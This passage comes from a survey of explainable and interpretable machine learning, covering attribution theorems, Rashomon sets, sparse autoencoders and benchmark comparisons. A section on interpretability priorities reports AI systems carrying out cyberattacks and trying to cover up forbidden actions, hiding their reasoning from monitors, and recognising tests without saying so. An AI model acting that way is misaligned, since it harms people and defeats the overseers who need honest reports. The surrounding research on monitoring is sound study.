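| First lender's network | 10% | 20% | 30% | 70% |
| Second lender's formula | 10% | 35% | 45% | 70% |

An applicant with both features gets the same prediction and the same Shapley values from both lenders. Clearing the debt would lower the risk to 30% at the first lender but only to 45% at the second, and nobody could work that out from the Shapley values.

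A feature can have a Shapley value of zero even when it affects the prediction. If a new job by itself lowers the predicted risk by 15 points, but its interaction with high debt adds 30, the new job's Shapley value for an applicant with both is −15 + 15 = 0, because the two features split the 30 points equally. Without the new job, that applicant's predicted risk would be 15 points lower.

Listing the combinations separately would solve this problem. Bordt and von Luxburg define a series of explanations that list pairs, then triples and so on. The longer lists are harder to read and estimate. In a test with up to a million samples, Bordt and von Luxburg could measure a three-way term precisely but could only detect a seven-way term.

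The equal-weight surrogate instead gives each feature points equal to the average effect of adding it to every possible set of the other features, with each set counting equally. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) credits the result to Hammer and Holzman. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a short proof by differentiating the surrogate's squared error and checking that these averages make every derivative zero.

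With two features, a feature can be added only to the empty set or to the set containing the other feature, and Shapley's formula also gives each set a weight of ½. With three features, the weights differ.

| Features already present | Weight in the Shapley value | Weight in the equal-weight surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither of the others | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Only one of them | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Only the other one | 1/6 | 1/4 |
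| Both of the others | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 70% for applicants with high debt, a missed payment and a new job, and 10% for everyone else. For an applicant with all three, the Shapley values are 20 points each, which add up to the full 60-point difference. The equal-weight surrogate gives 15 points each and predicts a risk of 40% for the same applicant. A regression needs Kernel SHAP's unequal weights to produce Shapley values, as *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains. If the model had only pairwise terms, the two methods would give the same points, because both split a pairwise term equally between its two features.

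### What attributions cannot distinguish

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for many models these predictions can be no better than random guessing.

Suppose debt is now a percentage of income, and the applicant's is 60%. Two models give these risks.

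| Debt as a share of income | 0% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| Model B | 10% | 50% | 45% | 40% |

If the baseline is someone with no debt, both SHAP and integrated gradients must attribute 30 points to debt in either model, since the attributions have to add up to 40 − 10. But reducing the debt to 50% of income lowers the risk by five points in model A and raises it by five points in model B.

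The proof extends this trick to any number of features. It leaves the model alone near the applicant and changes it elsewhere until the attribution reaches whatever value one likes. A model in which risk rises with debt can then have the same attribution as one in which risk falls. For someone who sees only the attributions, the worst-case result is:

chance of recognizing a rising model + chance of recognizing a falling model ≤ 1

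Guessing at random also achieves 1. The theorem covers methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients, whose attributions add up to the difference from the comparison. In an additive model, each feature's attribution must also depend only on that feature's own curve. The theorem further requires that the feature take a range of values, that some of the comparison cases lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of models be flexible enough for the proof. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not. The lender's original yes/no features don't qualify either, because they take only two values.

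A worst-case theorem does not show whether training ever produces models like B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well attribution methods could predict whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

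These tests evaluate SHAP on a question it was not designed to answer, but people do use it this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

They suggest running the model on altered cases and looking at the results. If there is a limit on how fast the output can change, enough random queries will detect almost any feature that matters. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect an effect of the size they specify more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The applicant who wants to know about clearing one debt needs only one query.

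### When an explanation adds information

Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation reveals anything about the model's other predictions that the applicant's own prediction does not.

The user starts with all the models they consider possible, such as all decision trees. Seeing the prediction for one applicant rules out some of them, and seeing the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample of other applicants, there is some chance that it rules out at least one pattern of predictions that the first applicant's prediction alone left possible. This is a very weak requirement, but common methods fail to meet it when the possible models are complicated enough.

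| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with a limit on the gradient and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP, with absent features filled in independently | Trees of any depth | Trees with a depth limit |
| Anchor: a rule that holds for a stated share of cases | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees with a depth limit, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
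| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth, if a closer counterfactual may exist | Trees with a depth limit, or any tree if the counterfactual is the closest one |

The negative proofs all use the same idea. For any finite set of other applicants, and any predictions for them that were possible before the explanation, a flexible enough model can produce those predictions by changing only in tiny regions around those applicants, while the explanation stays the same. Limiting a tree's depth prevents this because it limits the number of leaves. The closest counterfactual is informative because everyone more similar to the applicant than the counterfactual must get the same decision as the applicant, so the explanation describes a whole region.

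The result for gradients qualifies a point Bilodeau and colleagues make in favour of simple methods. The gradient at 60% would distinguish model A from model B, but it might reverse at 59.9% if nothing limits how fast it changes.

SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if their curves can be arbitrarily jagged. This is compatible with Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem, because SHAP still recovers the height of the debt curve at the applicant's own level of debt. But a jagged curve could have any height at the next level. Günther and colleagues prove that no finite number of SHAP explanations determines the whole curve, whereas the model's owner can plot it directly from the model.

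These theorems concern what a user can conclude with certainty. A user who thinks jagged models are unlikely could still draw probable conclusions from an explanation, which Günther and colleagues leave to future work. They don't object to using explanations as a rough guide when debugging. For high-stakes uses, they propose supplying the explanation together with a guarantee about how complicated the model is.

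This is weaker support for interpretable modelling than it may seem. SHAP is informative for trees under any depth limit, even one of a thousand levels, so a model can meet the theorem's condition and still be far too large to read.

### Why many good models may include a simple one

Whether the lender needs a complicated model at all depends on the data. The Rashomon set makes this question precise. For a class of models *F* and a tolerance θ, it is:

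*R*(*F*, θ) = all *f* in *F* with error(*f*) ≤ error of the best model in *F* + θ

The error is the average loss on the training data. Breiman named the Rashomon effect after Kurosawa's film, in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) also defines the Rashomon ratio, the share of the model class that belongs to the Rashomon set.

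The lender can lend or refuse in each of the table's four rows, which gives 16 possible rules. On the 400 old loans, the best rule is wrong 22.5% of the time. The next two rules, lending to everyone and refusing anyone who has missed a payment, are each wrong 32.5% of the time. With a tolerance of six percentage points, the Rashomon set contains only the best rule, so the Rashomon ratio is 1/16.

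Semenova and colleagues first prove the link between large sets and simple models for a random sample. If 1% of 100,000 models are good, a random 526 of them will almost certainly include a good one. They admit that simple models are not a random sample, so they also prove a version with more realistic assumptions:

1. Every good complicated model has a simple model close to it.
2. Models that are close together have similar errors.
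3. The Rashomon set is large enough to contain whole balls of models, where a ball is everything within a certain distance of its centre.

The simple model closest to a ball's centre lies inside the ball, so it is good too. Each separate ball therefore adds at least one simple, accurate model. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) illustrates this with a set that fits four balls and so contains at least four simpler models.

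These conditions are hard to check for most algorithms and datasets. Semenova and colleagues suggest searching for an interpretable model when several very different algorithms perform about equally well, because this may indicate a large Rashomon set.

### How noise helps simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that large sets might be common in areas such as lending and criminal justice because the outcomes are noisy.

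Suppose staff record the wrong outcome for a random 20% of the lender's old loans. On average, a rule's measured error becomes 20% plus 0.6 times its old error. The best rule's error rises from 22.5% to 33.5%, and the error from lending to everyone rises from 32.5% to 39.5%. The gap between them shrinks from ten points to six. As a result, with the same tolerance, the set now has three rules instead of one, including the simplest possible rule.

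Semenova and colleagues' argument is longer and has four steps:

1. Noise pushes error rates towards 50%, which makes the loss vary more from case to case.
2. With more variation, accuracy on the training data is a less reliable guide to accuracy on new cases. (They prove this for an upper limit on the difference, not for the difference itself.)
3. Analysts notice the problem when they test on data they have held back, and they switch to a simpler class of models. In experiments with CART, the best depth fell as noise rose.
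4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class, so an even simpler one may be among them.

They prove the last step for full decision trees on yes/no features, if every leaf of every good tree is right by a clear margin and some features are useless by themselves. For ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights, they prove directly that adding noise to the features raises the Rashomon ratio. They concede that for trees in general, the link between noise and larger sets rests mostly on experiments. In 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average as they added noise to the outcomes.

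None of this guarantees an accurate simple model for a particular dataset. The Rashomon ratio compares models with the best in their own class, so it can be high even when every model in the class is poor. For example, a tree with one leaf must either lend to everyone or refuse everyone, so its class contains only two rules. On the original loans, one of these is better than the other, which makes the ratio 1/2 instead of 1/16. But the better rule is still ten points less accurate than the lender's best rule. Only the test in step 3 would show this loss of accuracy.

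Noise can also make simple models competitive by making every model worse. The gap in measured error between lending to everyone and using the best rule shrank only because both errors rose. A lender that can correct its records should do so before concluding that a simple rule is good enough.

A large Rashomon set also limits what explanations can achieve. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If store cards and high debt always go together, as in the earlier example, one model can use the debt and another the card, and both make the same predictions for every real applicant. A faithful ranking puts debt first for one model and the card first for the other, so it changes whenever retraining produces the other model. A ranking can stay stable only by misdescribing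 a model or leaving the two features unranked.

Simple models also have weaknesses. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that small changes to the inputs can make a short rule list wrong about many cases, unless one outcome is much more common than the other. An organization with a large Rashomon set can respond by switching to another good model, but each additional model it discloses leaks more information about the training data.

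### Simple models that nobody can read

The proof assistant Lean verified the proof in *The Attribution Impossibility*, so the conclusion follows from its assumptions. The lender would still have to check whether those assumptions fit its data, and no proof can show whether its credit officers understand a model or an explanation. Günther and colleagues point out that no presentation can restore information that an explanation lacks. People may also fail to find information that the explanation does contain.

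Mathematical definitions of simplicity are also a poor substitute for understanding. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) proves an encouraging result about replacing a complicated decision rule with a tree. Suppose that, however the cases are distributed, some tree of depth *d* agrees with the rule slightly more often than chance, with an error of at most ½ − γ. Then for any target error ε there is a tree that achieves it with a depth of at most:

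(*d* ÷ 2γ²) × log(1 ÷ 2ε)

The proof builds the tree in rounds. Each round replaces every leaf with a small tree that does better than chance on the cases that reach it. If the small trees are right 60% of the time and the target error is 5%, the formula's upper limit on the full tree's depth is more than 100 times the depth of the small trees. The actual tree could be much shallower, but a person could not read one that deep.

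A model can also look complicated by a mathematical measure but be easy to explain. Bordt and von Luxburg measured how much various models relied on combinations of features, and found that the nearest-neighbour classifier relied on them heavily. This classifier predicts the most common outcome among the most similar past cases, so a lender using it could explain a decision by showing the applicant those cases.

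## Large neural networks

A lender that wants a readable model can train a rule list or an additive model, but no established method builds a leading language model in a form that people can read. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and some have trillions of adjustable numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how such a network learns but not what it learns.

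Most researchers therefore explain language models after training, which makes their work XAI as defined here. Those who work on mechanistic interpretability also start with a black box, but they hope to end up with an account of the network's actual calculation, like the one the lender's table gives.

### Finding features inside a network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer updates the list, and the model uses the final version to predict the next token. In mechanistic interpretability, a feature is a property that the activations encode, such as "this passage is about a bridge", whereas the lender's features are inputs. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka formally define such a feature as a direction in the space of activations.

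Researchers found neurons (single units of a network) that seemed to respond to several unrelated features, though ideally each would correspond to one. The most famous example, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network with more features than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons.

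Suppose one layer of the lender's network has two neurons but must represent three facts. It represents high debt as (1, 0), a missed payment as (0, 1) and a new job as (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is active for both high debt and a new job, so nobody can interpret it by itself. The activations (0.6, 0.8) are also ambiguous, since they could mean a new job or a mixture of high debt and a missed payment.

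A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to untangle the first:

1. They run the original network on a lot of text and record its activations, *h*.
2. An encoder converts each *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to reconstruct *h*.
4. Training adjusts both parts to minimize: squared reconstruction error + λ × total feature strength.
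5. A language model then labels each feature, usually by looking at passages that activate it.

In the example, the autoencoder would represent (0.6, 0.8) as a new job with strength 1, because a mixture of debt and a missed payment would need a total strength of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. This choice relies on a guess that few things are true at once, and it would be wrong for an applicant who actually had some debt and a partly missed payment.

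The autoencoder is a surrogate for one layer's activity, so Rudin's objection to surrogates applies to it. It doesn't reconstruct the activations exactly, and the part it misses may matter. The label is another approximation.

### Testing causes inside the network

A feature that is active whenever a passage mentions bridges might have no effect on what the model writes. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and let the rest of the network run. They can steer the model by replacing the activations *h* with *h* + α*w*, where *w* is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the change. They can also copy some activations from one run into another, which is called activation patching.

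The usual tests of feature attribution change only the input, so they can't distinguish between different calculations that give the same outputs. Suppose a researcher claims that one neuron in the lender's network detects when an applicant has both high debt and a missed payment, and then adds 30 percentage points to the risk. Removing the debt from the refused applicant's form lowers the risk from 70% to 30%, but this would happen whichever calculation the network used. To test the claim, the researcher should leave the form unchanged and switch off the neuron. If the claim is right, the risk will fall from 70% to 40%.

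If the risk stays at 70%, the neuron may be irrelevant, or another neuron may do the same job. As with masking tests, the change may also put the network in a state that no real applicant would produce.

Researchers also look for circuits, which are groups of connected components that together perform a task. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, find an earlier "A" and the token that came after it. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this explanation covers only part of the route from input to output. A complete explanation would also show how the model recognizes the repeating pattern and how it gets from the earlier "B" to the prediction.

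Researchers check a proposed circuit by testing how closely it reproduces the full network's performance on the task. Some researchers trace circuits between learned features instead of the network's own components. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), a forum post about the small language model GPT-2, first replaces each component with a transcoder, which learns to predict the component's output from its input. The resulting circuit describes the replacement network, so researchers still have to test whether the original network works the same way.

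### Two communities with similar methods

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared in posts by OpenAI researchers in 2020 and 2021. They were studying networks that classify images, and Olah wanted to distinguish their work from saliency maps, which were attracting increasing scepticism.

Some of these researchers moved to Anthropic, another AI company, and switched to language models in 2021. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been examining the insides of such models since about 2016. They had studied individual neurons and had trained probes, which are simple classifiers that test whether activations contain a piece of information, such as a word's part of speech. They had argued about whether a successful probe shows that the model uses the information. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the newcomers often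 reinvented these methods and repeated the arguments.

The two groups had little contact at first. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, drawn by the argument that language models could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding them would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared their work on forums, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publication altogether, because they thought it would help people build dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers didn't know the other community existed, and when its papers reached academic conferences, these researchers complained that it ignored years of earlier work.

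Saphra and Wiegreffe find that "mechanistic" now has four meanings. It can describe research on causal mechanisms, any study of a model's internals, work by the newer community, or interpretability research in general. Its use can be inconsistent. For example, a 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, counted activation patching as mechanistic but excluded the paper it credited with the technique. NLP researchers have increasingly adopted the label anyway, partly because it attracts students and funding.

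Recent surveys treat mechanistic interpretability as part of a larger field. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka class it as post-hoc XAI, and as model-specific because researchers need access to the network's internals. Barez, Saphra and colleagues treat it as one approach to interpretability alongside feature attribution and probing. They compare circuit discovery to work from the 1990s that extracted simple state machines from neural networks. That earlier work had much in common with TREPAN.

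The methods have also converged. The Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, averages gradients over many positions in a text to read out the concepts in a model's middle layers. The saliency maps that Olah wanted to move away from were also based on gradients.

Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain how a network computes its output, while feature attribution aims to identify which inputs mattered. This difference is the best argument for treating them separately and a good reason to require different evidence for each, but both still explain a black box.

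### Whether the features are useful

If sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses, those features should help people detect concepts and control what the model writes. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each of two layers in each model, they took 500 concepts from the labels of existing autoencoder features. A language model then wrote 72 training examples containing each concept, and responses without the concept served as a comparison.

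The detection score is the chance that a passage containing the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the model had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers. Another language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for use of the concept, relevance and fluency, and a low grade on any of them greatly reduced the overall score.

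| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA: retrain the model through a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1: learn one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means: subtract average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
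| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |

The autoencoders did much worse at detection than a method that counts words. Part of the problem was the feature labels, which Wu and colleagues say tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas. When they used the training examples to choose the feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the autoencoders contained features that matched most concepts. But choosing features this way requires labelled examples, and not needing them is one of the main advantages of autoencoders.

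Methods that detected concepts better were not better at steering. The clearest example is the linear probe, which was among the best detectors but almost useless for steering. A direction can reliably indicate that a concept is present even if the model does not use that direction to produce the concept, so the NLP researchers' old argument about probes still matters.

AxBench tests only some of the uses of autoencoders. Prompting controls a model without revealing anything about its internals, and the simpler detectors work only if someone names the concept in advance. An autoencoder might reveal a feature that nobody thought to look for, as the additive model did with chest pain in the pneumonia data.

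Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results in 2025 for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks, which put the features to practical use. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and judge its progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda favoured proxy tasks, which are testable problems on today's models that stand in for the larger aim.

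Later work is more favourable to autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to LoRA's performance on AxBench by using supervision to select and label the features. This is a large improvement, but LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison.

Other researchers have returned to studying single neurons, which requires no extra training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model.

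Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The audit counted the two directions of a neuron's activity separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata calls the new view a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one function. If the hypothesis is right, many researchers have been training autoencoders to interpret networks that were already mostly readable.

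### Anthropic's change of priorities

Even if a model's features were readable, the connections between them would still need explaining. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies this problem in a one-layer model. Because features share a limited number of activations, the weights can show a strong connection between two features that are never active together. Someone reading the weights like a computer program would see a step that the model never carries out.

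Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had shifted towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalize.

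One reason is that people may become less able to supervise models by reading what they write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Another reason is that AI systems have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did, and its own written account may leave that out.

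Anthropic's newer tools translate activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must contain much of the information in the activation. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its answers.

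However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. The two models could in principle develop a private code, or produce a fluent description with false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. Such checks help address Lipton's concern about plausible but false explanations.

Anthropic doesn't consider activation monitoring reliable enough to be a main safeguard, according to 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese summary of Lindsey's update. Monitoring can still catch problems that people would miss by reading the model's output. Catching such problems is a much more modest standard than complete explanation, and it is easier to test because researchers can count the additional problems a monitor finds and the false alarms it raises.

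### Training language models to be readable

Developers could also train networks that are less tangled in the first place. Barez and colleagues list several ways to do this, including sparse features, connections and attention.

Suppose two neighbouring layers have 1,000 neurons each, with a million connections between them. If each neuron in the second layer keeps only ten incoming connections, 10,000 remain. A researcher could trace the inputs to any one neuron by hand, but nobody could take in all 10,000 connections at once. In Lipton's terms, the network would be easier to decompose but still not simulatable.

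The restriction also removes 99% of the weights that training could have used to fit the data. A sparse network of the same width would usually predict text less well, and making it wider to compensate would take more memory and computation. How much capability is lost depends on how severe the restriction is and how well the hardware handles sparse networks. Developers competing to build the most capable model have a strong reason to avoid any loss, and as of 2026 sparse training is not an established way to build such models.

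Named concepts are even harder to scale up. The lender's concept bottleneck needs only two concepts, but a general language model would need them for every subject people might ask about. Its designers could restrict it to a narrow task, where a short list is enough. Otherwise they would have to add a channel for everything the list leaves out. The model could then use that channel to bypass the named concepts, much as smaller concept networks can encode extra information in their concept scores.

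Making a neural network easier to interpret does not always make it perform worse. Cammarata added later architectural improvements to InceptionV1, the image network in which researchers had found some of the most confusing neurons, and retrained it. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version, which had the same size and training data. Engineers had introduced those improvements to help deep networks learn, and the gain in interpretability was accidental.

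## Benchmark tests of accuracy and faithfulness

Researchers who build interpretable models have to show that restricting a model doesn't make its predictions much worse, so their benchmarks mostly measure accuracy. XAI researchers leave the model as it is and have to show that their explanations describe it correctly, so they measure faithfulness. Neither kind of test involves human participants.

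### Early comparisons of accuracy

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by Hand that, across a widely used collection of datasets, simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Whether the difference matters depends on the use. Suppose a lender's best model prevents ten errors per 100 applicants, compared with lending to everyone, and a simpler model prevents nine. With 100,000 applicants, the simpler model makes 1,000 more errors.

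Rudin's best-known example is the rule list that performed about as well as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida, with similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. But this comparison is a poor test of whether complexity improves accuracy. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, without a standard machine learning algorithm, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison suggests that courts gained no accuracy from using a secret model, but it is weak evidence about neural networks.

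In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that black boxes performed no better than interpretable models on FICO's data, and an additive model by Rudin's own team won a prize.

Rudin also doubts that a fixed dataset is a fair test. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. A benchmark holds the data fixed, so it can't measure this benefit. (Explanations of a black box might have exposed some of the same errors.)

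Benchmarks can also exaggerate differences between methods. Rudin points out that papers reporting small gains often get rejected, which encourages researchers to tune their own method carefully and competing methods poorly. A comparison is more convincing when the people running it have no method of their own to promote.

### Accuracy in two public-policy tasks

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It’s Just Not That Simple*, compared seven models and a baseline on two tasks. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of about 21,600 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. Bell and colleagues tuned each model over a large grid of settings and tested it on held-out data.

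They assumed that the school could tutor only 25% of students and the assessors could visit only 25% of houses. They therefore measured both ordinary accuracy and precision among the top 25%, which is the share of those flagged cases that were correct.

| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (black box) | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
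| Random forest (black box) | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Logistic regression (interpretable) | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Decision tree (interpretable) | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |
| Baseline | 77% | 20% | 75% | 20% |

The best interpretable model came within about one percentage point of the best black box in accuracy on both tasks. Their precision was the same for students, but for houses XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, was seven points ahead. Out of every 1,000 houses flagged, XGBoost would be right about 850 times and the decision tree about 780 times. This difference barely shows in accuracy because most houses are clearly cheap, and even the baseline is right about three-quarters of the time.

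Two features in the student data, absences and failed classes, also wrongly included the year the models were supposed to predict. This makes the tie less informative than it looks, since a feature that partly reveals the answer can make the task easy enough for a simple model to match a complex one. Bell and colleagues thought the flaw harmless because it helped every model.

Bell and colleagues then tested how well people understood the models, with 168 people who worked in education and 168 in real estate. Each participant saw one black box and one interpretable model. They tried to predict each model's output for a given student or house, and to name the feature that mattered most to the model overall. There was no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of model, and participants found the interpretable ones more confusing.

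Bell and colleagues conclude that a black box may be both the most accurate model and the easiest to understand. Their experiment doesn't quite test this, because the black box they showed people was the random forest, not XGBoost, which was more accurate. The random forest had the same precision as the decision tree on the housing data, and the same precision as the linear regression participants saw on the student data. It remains open whether people would have understood XGBoost equally well.

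### Tabular data in 2025 and 2026

Two datasets are too few to settle a general question, but many of the larger collections have problems. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues built *TabArena* (2025), a continually updated benchmark, by checking 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks by hand and keeping 51. They discarded duplicates, artificial data, data that wasn't truly tabular and data whose preparation had leaked the answer. Only 13 of the 196 datasets in one earlier benchmark met their criteria.

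Erickson and colleagues began with 16 models, including explainable boosting machines and linear models. They tried most models with their default settings and 200 random alternatives, and consulted the developers about which settings to search. They also combined several tuned versions of each model, which usually gave the best results. This is a fair way to test how accurate an algorithm can be, but it suits black boxes better than interpretable models. If the lender averaged the predictions of 100 small decision trees, nobody could read the result as a small tree.

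The strongest competitors are now tabular foundation models, which are neural networks already trained on many other tables, often artificial ones. Such a network takes the lender's past loans as part of its input and predicts the outcome for a new applicant without further training. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on one of these networks, gives the standings as of October 2026 on TabArena and on a larger benchmark, BeyondArena. The scores are Elo ratings, as in chess. A model with a 400-point lead should win about ten comparisons out of eleven.

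| Model | TabArena (51 datasets) | BeyondArena (142 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM (foundation model) | 1,781 | 1,274 |
| Causilo (foundation model) | 1,780 | 1,329 |
| TabPFN-2.6 (foundation model) | 1,577 | 1,176 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees, tuned and combined) | 1,411 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees, tuned and combined) | 1,359 | 1,113 |

All of these are black boxes. TabFM's Elo lead over LightGBM implies that it should win about 89% of comparisons on TabArena but only about 67% on BeyondArena. Elo ratings count a narrow win the same as a large one, and the differences in accuracy are more modest. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage of foundation models over boosted trees at two to four percentage points. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores of 0.854 for the foundation model TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 datasets, with a 95%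 confidence interval for the difference of 0.010 to 0.047.

Rudin's claim that algorithms tend to perform about equally well on tabular data needs an update, because it was about boosted trees, random forests and earlier neural networks, and the best black boxes have improved since. An interpretable model that matched XGBoost in 2018 has to perform somewhat better to match the best black boxes of 2026.

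On some problems, interpretable models still match the accuracy of less interpretable ones. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine with nine other models, including boosted trees and foundation models. In one set of comparisons, the interpretable model scored 0.8430 and the best foundation model 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance to ignore differences below 0.005, so by that standard the interpretable model was no worse than any competitor in any of their comparisons. It also took a tenth of a second to generate predictions for 88,413 people, while the foundation model took about 19 minutes.

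Its predictions correlated at only 0.83 with those of the foundation models, so models with nearly the same score could still give the same person different risk estimates. This is another example of the Rashomon effect. Heart disease predicted from a survey is also a noisy outcome, and the theorems above give reason to expect good simple models for such outcomes.

Black-box models are more accurate on other problems. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on datasets dominated by interactions among many features but remain competitive on small tables. A pairwise term corrected the lender's additive model, but would not have been enough if the risk had depended on an interaction among five features.

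Accuracy also depends on which interpretable model is used. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, tuning each one. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, generally did best at predicting a number. No method was consistently ahead at choosing between two classes, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best. Methods that search for very small models took much longer to train.

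Billa and colleagues did not include black boxes, so their results can't show how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. They do show that a lender who switches to a black box after trying one inaccurate decision tree has not tested whether an interpretable model would work. The lender would need to try several kinds of interpretable model and compare them with a current foundation model on its own loans.

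### Images and text

Rudin agrees that deep learning brought major gains in accuracy on images, but argues that networks can keep most of that accuracy while gaining an interpretable stage. The evidence comes from tests that compared the accuracy of prototype networks with that of the ordinary networks they were built from. These tests isolate the effect of adding prototypes, but they don't show that a prototype network can match the best available image model, which may be much larger and trained on far more data.

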